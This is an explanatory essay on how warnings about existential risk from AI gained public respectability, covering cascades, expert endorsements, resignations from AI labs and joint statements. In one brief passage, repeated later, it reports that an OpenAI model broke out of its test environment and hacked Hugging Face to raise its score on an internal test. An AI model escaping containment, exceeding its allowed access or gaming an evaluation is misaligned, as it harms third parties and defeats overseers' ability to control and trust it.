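# Making the debate about transformative AI respectable: spokespeople, testable forecasts and replies to critics

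## What is claimed, and what it means for a claim to become respectable

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Since the 1960s, a small number of scientists and writers have argued that people may build it, perhaps soon, and that it could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. For decades, most of their colleagues treated the idea as science fiction. By 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were publishing proposals for how governments should handle it. We can study how the warnings gained this attention without first deciding whether they are right.

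### Four claims that people run together

The advocates' case has four parts:

1. Transformative AI is possible.
2. It may come soon.
3. It may go catastrophically wrong.
4. Societies should do something about it now.

A person can stop at any of these claims. A few AI researchers have rejected even the first. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, collected examples in his book *Human Compatible*, and Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2020) reproduces several. A report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, called superhuman robots probably impossible. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably beat humans at short-term memory, so by Kelly's reasoning humans could not be called smarter than chimpanzees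 either. This answers the objection that the comparison is meaningless, but it doesn't settle how far above humans a machine could get.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, did not accept the second claim. He compared concern about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri, according to *The AI Wars* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Russell answered this line of thought by comparing the problem to an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. If astronomers found one, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. So a person can reject the second claim and still accept the fourth, provided that preparation would take long enough.

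Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, objected to the third. He expected AI to lack the drives that make people harm each other, and he saw no reason to build a self-preservation instinct into a machine. Advocates answer that the danger does not depend on such drives. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the humans who set its objectives, a problem they trace to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, retells the stock example of an AI that manages a factory, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts the Earth into paperclips. GiveWell thinks this story unlikely, but the general point is that an agent with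 a harmless-looking goal may still seek vast resources to meet it, including resources that people need to live. LeCun and Russell mainly disagree about whether the systems engineers actually build will pursue goals this single-mindedly, which no thought experiment can settle.

The fourth claim is a judgement about what to do, and people who accept the other three can still reject it or disagree about its content. Alexander's review quotes an old joke in which sceptics and believers both want a few bright people to start on the problem, without panic or a ban on research, and differ only in which part they stress. The joke is now out of date. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 company leaders who all took superintelligence (AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) seriously were lobbying Washington with rival plans, some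 for spreading powerful AI widely and some for containing it.

The claims should be kept separate because someone can accept some and doubt others, and asking whether they "believe in AI risk" loses most of that information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 90% chance that transformative AI is possible, a 50% chance that it arrives within twenty years if it is possible, and a 10% chance that it causes catastrophe if it arrives. The chance of catastrophe within twenty years is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5%. This person thinks the outcome advocates fear is very unlikely, but agrees with them on the first claim and is undecided on the second. They may well also agree on the fourth, since many people would pay a lot to remove a risk of that size.

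Russell argues only that machines will eventually become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that this is worth worrying about. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had explored much stranger and more specific scenarios. A reader can agree with Russell without accepting any of those scenarios.

### From Good to the alarm of 2026

- 1965: I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".
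- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and, soon afterwards, the end of the human era.
- 2000s: A few small institutes, among them the Singularity Institute in the United States and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made the subject their business.
- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in the year that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also issued public warnings.
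- 2023: Thousands of scientists and technology leaders called for a six-month halt to the development of more advanced models, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*.
- September 2026: AI executives and researchers urged governments and rivals to restrain the whole field, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

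The path looked less direct from inside the field. *Diary of a Doomer*, an AI researcher's memoir of more than a decade of arguing about the risk, describes open mockery in the early 2010s. From about 2016, a stranger at a conference would ask what the researcher worked on, hear that it was stopping AI from killing everyone, say "That's cool", and move on to computer vision. The researcher first took the end of the mockery for a breakthrough, but later decided that colleagues were politely changing the subject, as they would with a member of a cult.

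### What respectability is

A claim is respectable when people whose positions depend on their reputations can make it without losing those positions. Visible signs of this are that scientists can make the claim without harming their careers, journals and conferences will send papers arguing for it out for review, and legislators will repeat it in public.

The AI claims passed these tests at different times. The memoir dates the second to 2016, when a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared and a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on the subject. Governments followed in 2023. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records the first AI Safety Summit that November and the launch of British and American safety institutes. The career test is harder to date, because the people who fail it mostly keep quiet. One commenter on *The inordinately slow spread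 of good AGI conversations in ML* had tried to raise large-scale risks with colleagues at a big technology company's AI lab, and concluded that most practitioners respond to social reward and punishment on such questions and little to good arguments. That is one person's recollection, though it agrees with the memoir.

It is easy to confuse whether a claim is respectable with whether it is true. In 2003 presidents and newspaper editors could say that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction without damaging their reputations, although it did not have them. Alfred Wegener correctly argued that continents move, but his theory was disreputable among geologists for decades.

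Respectability also differs from agreement. The stranger at the conference had no objection to the researcher's work but did not share the worry behind it. Advocates can misread this tolerance. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares took the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he co-wrote, as evidence that the world was ready to discuss the problem openly. Much of that praise came from people with no earlier tie to him or his co-author. It is some evidence of respectability, since those people put their names to it, but very little evidence of how many readers agree, since publishers do not print refusals to endorse a book.

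Salience, or how much attention people pay to a matter, can move in the opposite direction from belief. In Alexander's history of online atheism, the movement dominated internet argument in the 2000s and then collapsed, although people stayed as atheist as before or became more so. They had just stopped wanting to hear about it. Everyone could likewise come to accept a warning about AI without caring about it.

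Voicing a concern also doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic.

### How a claim gains standing

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, proposed the respectability cascade in a 2019 post and described it again in *The Rise And Fall Of Online Culture Wars* (2021). At first, a fair number of people hold a view that no respectable person can voice. The first to say it aloud have little reputation to lose. Others attack them, but afterwards they are, in Alexander's phrase, "still basically standing". Someone slightly more respectable notices, decides that speaking is less risky than they had thought, and speaks too.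 Each new speaker reduces the risk for the next, until only a minor stigma remains.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already formalized this logic in 1978. In his example, each of a hundred people has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. If the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person acts alone, the second follows, and eventually all hundred act. If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person acts and nobody follows, even though the two crowds hold almost identical private views. Long silence about a claim is therefore weak evidence that nobody believes it, and if many people suddenly start voicing it, they may have believed it all along.

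The theory predicts that speakers will rise in standing over time, and that progress will stall when no one of the necessary standing speaks up. Russell began warning in 2013. According to the memoir, that should have ended the complaint that no serious person was worried, but researchers in deep learning (the many-layered neural networks then taking over the field) dismissed him as a relic of an older kind of AI. They looked up to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, who all played the risk down at the time. Speakers with that standing came forward only in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio went public with their alarm. AI fits badly with the order in which Alexander elsewhere guesses that new ideas spread, which starts with a few mad geniuses, then moves to artists and writers, academics, journalists, the educated public, everyone else, and finally government (Scene Wiki's *respectability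 cascade* preserves the passage). With AI, a celebrity physicist and a celebrity businessman spoke up years before most specialists, and governments were holding summits within months of the 2023 warnings.

Alexander built the theory from taboos that had faded, such as those on atheism and homosexuality. His examples don't include taboos that never faded, so they can't be used to estimate how often such a cascade fails. A cascade can also make something less acceptable. In *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*, Alexander describes how a neutral word becomes an insult. A few people declare it offensive, considerate people stop using it, and soon only inconsiderate people still do, so using it really does signal ill will.

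*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible as people meet it more often. Psychologists had shown that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so repetition alone can make it seem more likely. People then keep repeating the claim for two reasons. Some adopt it because they take others' apparent belief as evidence. Others profess it, or hide their doubts, to stay in good standing. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs", a description that fits anyone who recruits famous people to warn about AI.

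Endorsements from several experts are stronger evidence for a warning if the experts reached their views independently. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a warning is true, and an expert is 1.5 times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, so the observer should end near 85%. If nine of the ten experts copied the first, the list of names looks the same, but the multiplier is only 1.5 and the observer should end near 13%.

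In a respectability cascade, people start saying what they already believed, whereas in an availability cascade they come to believe, or pretend to believe, what they keep hearing. Researchers could in principle distinguish the two with anonymous surveys taken before and after, because private belief should hold steady in a respectability cascade and rise in an availability cascade.

Neither process includes a check on whether the claim is true. One depends on the social penalty for speaking and the other on repetition, and both can rise or fall whatever the facts are. A cascade can therefore spread a true warning as easily as a false one, which is why Kuran and Sunstein allow that these campaigns sometimes do good. They propose better insulating civil servants from mass demands for regulation and creating an accessible scientific database so that people rely less on popular perceptions.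 Evidence from outside the cascade can separate true warnings from false ones. In *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Matuschak quotes Bengio's April 2023 remark that he would probably not have signed the call for a halt a year earlier. Bengio gave the unexpected acceleration of AI as his reason. If he described his reasoning accurately, his signature added new information, and more of it than a signature from someone impressed by his.

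The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support without losing office. Joseph Overton, of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, observed in the 1990s that this range is narrow. Lehman (2009), the center's president, recalled that colleagues named the idea after Overton following his death in 2003. The term now commonly covers any position that people can hold in public without political damage. *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports the center's view that the window moves when ideas change among voters rather than among politicians. On that view, a campaign that persuades a senator but not the voters has gained little. The center has an interest in this theory, because its own work is to change what the public will accept. One commenter on *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, a post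 on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that anyone can steer the window and calls its shifts chaotic and unpredictable.

Support for slowing AI development has grown, at least inside the industry. In 2023 it was protesters who demanded that the companies halt. By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to back an international means of slowing development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A cascade could explain this shift, but so could evidence. That same month one of OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to raise its score on an internal test, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*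 (2026).

### Who is arguing

The advocates accept all four claims in some form, but they agree on less than outsiders suppose. Sceptics about capability reject the first or second. In the 2010s they said real AI was too far off to matter; now, according to the memoir, they say "AI is all hype".

Critics concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, often call their field AI ethics. Many of them hold the distraction hypothesis, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from what AI is doing to people now. Relations between the AI ethics and AI safety communities are poor. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) opens with a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had once thought the two terms were near synonyms but found on joining the field in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other".

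Companies' motives are the hardest to judge, because a warning can serve their interests. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, and Altman has proposed an international forum to certify countries and companies. Critics suspect regulatory capture, since the largest firms already have the lawyers and staff to meet such rules and start-ups do not, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and one could also argue that a company about to go public had reason to keep quiet. Company leaders also disagree. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed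 the employees' petition, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

The other parties are trying to persuade governments. The advocates want governments to restrain the companies, some of the companies now ask for the same, and critics of both want governments to look first at the harms AI is already causing.

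## Choosing who speaks

Few people who hear a warning about AI can check it. They have no access to unreleased models and little time for technical arguments, so they judge the person giving the warning. Three things make that person worth believing:

- Knowledge: the speaker is in a position to notice if the claim is false.
- Independence: the speaker gains nothing if listeners believe it.
- Cost: the speaker gave something up to say it.

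A speaker's knowledge helps audiences judge whether a warning is right, but independence and personal sacrifice help them judge only whether the speaker is sincere. People have little reason to give up much to deliver a warning they don't believe, so a large sacrifice screens out the insincere. It doesn't screen out people who are sincerely mistaken, such as the inventors who ruined themselves over perpetual-motion machines.

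Listeners are influenced by who makes an argument. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under trusted and distrusted names, and the articles under trusted names changed more minds. Four weeks later the difference had gone, apparently because readers remembered the argument and forgot who had made it. A speaker with no standing can make up for it by arguing against self-interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal could persuade about as well as a prosecutor if he argued for tougher courts.

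Spokespeople also need expertise in the subject of each claim they make. A machine-learning researcher may know something about how soon transformative AI will arrive, and a physicist probably doesn't, but neither is an authority on what a legislature should do about it.

### Five kinds of speaker

In the spring of 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote a newspaper article tied to a science-fiction film. They argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. Hawking was independent, since as a cosmologist he had nothing to sell. He also risked little by speaking, because one odd opinion about computers could hardly hurt such a famous scientist. His weak point was his knowledge of AI. Russell had that expertise, but the headline named Hawking.

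Elon Musk knew more about the subject than Hawking, having invested early in the AI company DeepMind. He also had little to gain in 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like "summoning the demon". But he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and in 2023 he signed the call for a six-month halt and launched a competitor, xAI, within a few months. By September 2026 he was backing a slowdown that would affect the company he headed, and a general slowdown can benefit whoever is behind. His warning had become weaker evidence than it was in 2014, so any judgement of a speaker's independence needs to be dated.

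On paper, Geoffrey Hinton is the strongest of the five. He did much of the early work behind modern neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize for it. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026), which removed his most obvious conflict of interest. It is harder to judge how much he sacrificed. At 75 he gave up less future income than a younger researcher would have, but he also told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, which is hard for a scientist to admit. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Yann LeCun, had stayed a professor in Montreal, so he had no company to leave and mainly risked the goodwill of his colleagues.

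Founders of a field can still cause trouble when they improvise numbers. In *The Problem*, a long statement of the advocates' case, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and also saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%. The second figure had no time limit, so the two don't strictly conflict, but an opponent could make them look contradictory by printing them side by side. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks also doesn't make him an expert on the odds of extinction, a question on which nobody has a track record.

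The head of an AI company knows things about unreleased models that no outsider can. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow the rate at which the best models improve. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. In November Amodei published a sequel that asked for legislation, including mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training.

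Amodei does badly on independence. Anthropic's seven founders are each getting roughly $29 billion, based on the figures in Gerut's *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (2026). It isn't obvious how that money might bias him, since AI stocks fell in the days after the September essay. His company has so far given up little. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) contrasts this with the temporary ban that a departing employee had suggested days before. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models that same month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told reporters that the companies' version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a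 lot". A law that bound Anthropic would make it give up far more than an essay did, so lobbying in earnest for the November proposal would be better evidence of sincerity.

The departing employee was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old with no public standing. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Chivers's summary in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon said Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed itself the only responsible lab.

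Coxon's financial sacrifice was unusually easy to check. He told Mills, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. But he had worked there for only four months, and he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. In a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Four months is the better figure, since it comes from Coxon himself and fits the vesting dates, but it is still short enough for Bremmer's objection to apply.

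Coxon had helped to build the models, but his job was not to make them safe, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His main factual claim was that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". He had spent three years at two labs, so he was in a good position to know this, and his colleagues could readily deny it.

### Why the least famous speaker reached furthest

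People more senior than Coxon had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023, by Lichtenberg's count. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping superintelligence under control, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's announcement and roughly 1 million for Sharma's, compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's.

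*Fortune* used generative AI as a research tool for that article, so the figures need a second source. Coxon's figure has several. The Associated Press put it above 100 million overnight, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Mills saw 115 million the day after the post, and the copy that Osterhout embedded shows 169 million. Sharma's figure is less certain. Particle News' *Anthropic safeguards research lead resigns with public warning* cites a *Forbes* count of about 1 million on the afternoon he resigned, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives more than 7 million. The lower number is probably an early count. For Leike, paddo's figure of 6 million matches Lichtenberg's, but paddo drew on *Fortune*, so it doesn't confirm the figure independently.

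| Speaker | Resigned from | Views within about a day | Latest count found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | unknown | 6.1 million (Lichtenberg only) |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | about 1 million | more than 7 million (The Deep Dive only) |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | more than 100 million | 169 million |

Coxon received about a hundred times as many views as Sharma on early counts, and roughly 25 times as many as either Sharma or Leike on later ones.

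paddo's explanation is that the building answered. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, that his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade was above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan "clearly on track". Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". The timing fits. Stanciuc, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), reported Hubinger's reply the next morning, before most of the views had come in. But senior people are also more likely to answer a post that is already spreading, so some of the causation may run the other way.

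Hubinger could say with authority that people at Anthropic believe AI might kill everyone, and the replies confirmed that they do. Many readers probably took the replies to confirm more than that. But his 10% is still a personal estimate, and three colleagues sharing his belief is not a test of whether it is true.

The audience had changed too. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks that by September people were more receptive than they had been to earlier warnings. That summer, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic had made a similar announcement, within about a week of each other. Martin also points to an Anthropic report on users who had sought its model's help with research that could help build bioweapons, and to the growing number of people who could see for themselves how capable AI had become.

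Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. When Hinton left Google, they were not a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Other polls found at least 71% opposed to having one nearby. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year. I find this the weakest explanation, because someone who objects to a higher electricity bill has no particular reason to fear extinction.

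The backlash may still have created an audience ready to think badly of AI companies. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning against data centres, and his letter spread much less widely.

Sharma's letter made no specific accusations, warned of a peril that came "not just from AI", and ended with a poem. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* made fun of it. Coxon, by contrast, wrote in short declarative sentences that named two companies. He also had help. *The Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three AI-policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes.

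Between February and September the wording, the press plan, the colleagues' replies, the recent incidents and the public mood all changed. With only two resignations to compare, nobody can say which change mattered most. Luck probably contributed too, since small early differences in who shares a post can have large effects later. Advocates who want to repeat the result can write plainly, brief a newspaper and find colleagues who will confirm the account under their own names, but they can't control incidents, the public mood or luck.

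None of these numbers measures persuasion. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the Associated Press was wrong to report 100 million views as 100 million people. At 169 million views, the post had about 791,000 likes, fewer than one for every 200 views. It had one repost for every thousand views, while Sharma's letter had about one for every 200 views in its first two days. Such low rates are to be expected when a post reaches far beyond the people who already care about its subject. Some of the people who shared it were mocking it, and others had agreed with its argument for years.

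Politicians' reactions are only slightly better evidence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the thread "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, promised a bill to pause AI development, but he was already drafting it. To show that Coxon changed minds, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after they read the thread, or compare readers with similar people who never saw it.

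### How a choice of speaker goes wrong

A famous person's name lends weight to claims that the person knows little about. Advocates answer that the 2014 article never rested on Hawking's authority, because Russell signed it too and had the expertise, and that Hawking's role was to get people to read it. That defence is fair, but it doesn't cover people who saw only the headline. Opponents of the warnings also rely on famous names. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and bestselling author, set out to separate AI safety from "AI doom" in a long essay (Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). A psychologist may have useful insight into whether intelligence brings a desire for power, but has no special knowledge of what the newest models do.

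Some spokespeople make the subject partisan. People often use signals from prominent people, called elite cues, as a shortcut to forming opinions, and a cue from someone they dislike can push them the other way. Musk campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024 and then led an effort to cut the federal government, so many Democrats now have a reason to distrust him that is unrelated to AI. Advocates try to solve this by gathering supporters who agree on little else. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, lists praise from the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Bengio. Of the three, only Bengio brings expertise in AI. Goldberg and Bannon are useful because each makes the view safer to hold among people who would ignore the other.

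A speaker can also polarise by taking an extreme position. Lambert observed that the views of the risk that reached the public in September were among the most extreme. Researchers with milder worries then have to explain why they disagree with the only view most people have heard.

Many listeners suspect that a warning from inside the industry is really an advertisement. Advocates point to insiders who lost money by speaking, such as Coxon, and to the number who now speak under their own names. In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video testimonies in which current and former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers said that their fears were sincere. One of them, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Anthropic's plan to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential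 risks to humanity" is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies routinely list remote dangers in investor filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Critics also suspect motives other than money. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined either company. Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, says Coxon timed his exit with help from effective altruists, members of a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety. He grants that Coxon is technically able and that his fear seems sincere. paddo replies that anyone leaving with a message arranges press coverage, and that none of this undermines the colleagues' confirmation.

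Both could be right. If Coxon held these views before he arrived, his resignation still shows that he meant them, but it is much weaker evidence of what he discovered there. The same caution applies to Hubinger, Marks and Benton, since people often go into safety research because they are already worried.

Leaving the labs doesn't always end a spokesperson's financial dependence on the industry, because an organisation independent of OpenAI's management can still depend on the price of AI shares. Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, runs on a grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. According to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), the next wave of that funding depends on two AI companies going public.

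Finally, for almost any eminent supporter there is an eminent opponent, such as LeCun or Andrew Ng. Advocates often reply, as Bensinger and colleagues do, that Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever are the three most cited living scientists in the field, but citations measure influence on research, not skill at forecasting catastrophe. An opponent's denial can also offset a supporter's endorsement. If an equally informed denial divides the odds by the same 1.5 that an endorsement multiplied them by in the earlier example, endorsements from Hinton and Bengio and a denial from LeCun together raise the odds only as much as one unopposed endorsement.

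The advocates' better reply is that a warning doesn't need unanimity to deserve attention. If two of three engineers thought a bridge might fall, few people would drive across it while the engineers argued. But one can also find two worried experts for many alarms that proved false. Surveying many researchers gives a fairer picture of expert opinion than quoting one prizewinner against another.

### A procedure

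The same steps serve an organiser choosing a speaker and a listener judging one.

1. Write down the sentence the speaker will defend, and note whether it concerns possibility, timing, danger or policy.
2. Ask how the speaker would find out if that sentence were false. If there is no good answer, add a specialist or choose a more modest sentence.
3. List what the speaker stands to gain, including shares, grants, a job and a following. Date the list, and if you are the organiser, publish it before a critic does.
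4. Look for a cost that an outsider can verify. A vesting date is better evidence than a statement of regret.
5. Find the people best placed to contradict the speaker, and see what they say under their own names.
6. Collect the speaker's earlier statements, especially any probabilities. Each number needs a time limit and a clear definition of the outcome.
7. Put the best-qualified opponent through steps 1 to 6.
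8. Decide in advance whose mind the speaker is supposed to change, and ask some of those people what they think before and after.

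## Drafting a joint statement

A lone speaker is easy to dismiss as an eccentric. A joint statement publishes all the signatories' names at once, so people who were waiting for many others to speak first can see that they have. But all the signatories have to accept the same wording.

Drafters can adjust a statement's specificity, breadth and risk. Specificity is how exactly the text says who should do what, and by when. Breadth is how much the signatories differ in field, politics and interests, which the number of names doesn't measure. Risk is what a person stands to lose by signing. Increasing one of these usually reduces another. A specific demand drives away people who share the worry but prefer a different remedy, and it makes signing riskier because critics can hold signatories to it later. Signing a riskier statement is better evidence of sincerity, but fewer people will do it.

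| Statement | Demand | Who signed | Cost of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI safe and useful | AI researchers, including sceptics | Almost none |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Researchers, executives, the public | High for anyone running a leading lab |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | None, beyond treating extinction risk as a global priority | Scientists and the heads of three leading labs | Some embarrassment |
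| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions hold | Scientists, clergy, celebrities, left and right | Low for most, higher inside the labs |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles | Unions, churches, campaign groups | Low |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for tools that could slow AI | Employees of AI companies | Low where the employer agreed |

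### From research to a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) asked only for more research on making AI systems do what people want. It mentioned "potential pitfalls", but neither extinction nor superintelligence. Over 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The prominent sceptics LeCun and Oren Etzioni signed, as did Bostrom and Hawking. The letter fits Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers agree that some bright people should start work.

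The list of signatories didn't show what each person feared. But the statement's request was small enough for someone to grant, and within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* also appeared in the magazine of the field's main professional association. By then, nearly 7,000 people had signed the statement.

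Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for much more. It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later reached 31,810. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who would have had to carry out the pause, did not sign.

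Such a specific demand gave critics plenty to attack. They complained that the letter slighted present harms, and they asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that the amount of computation used in training was a good proxy for a model's power, though the letter set no threshold. It answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, but it also conceded that the coordination the institute wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". These two answers are in tension, because a pause long enough to finish the work might also be long enough for rivals to catch up.

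Someone shared the letter before its release date, and pranksters added false signatures. Some of the real signatories then hedged. That isn't surprising, since the institute's staff had written the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and several heads of non-profits, and everyone else first learned of it when asked to sign.

No leading lab paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the companies to stop, and that they were locked in a "race to the bottom". The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed to other results: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These all followed the letter, but GPT-4 had come out only days before it, and legislators would probably have taken an interest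 in AI anyway.

### Twenty-two words

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement. *Statement on AI Risk* consists almost entirely of one sentence, which calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk that AI causes extinction, "alongside other societal-scale risks". Its two examples of such risks are pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed at launch. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had not signed the pause letter.

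The center explained above the sentence that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make this easier. It was also meant to create "common knowledge", which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A worried researcher can learn from an anonymous survey that colleagues are worried too, but with a public list of names, the researcher also knows that the head of the department has probably seen it. The organisers were, in effect, trying to start a respectability cascade.

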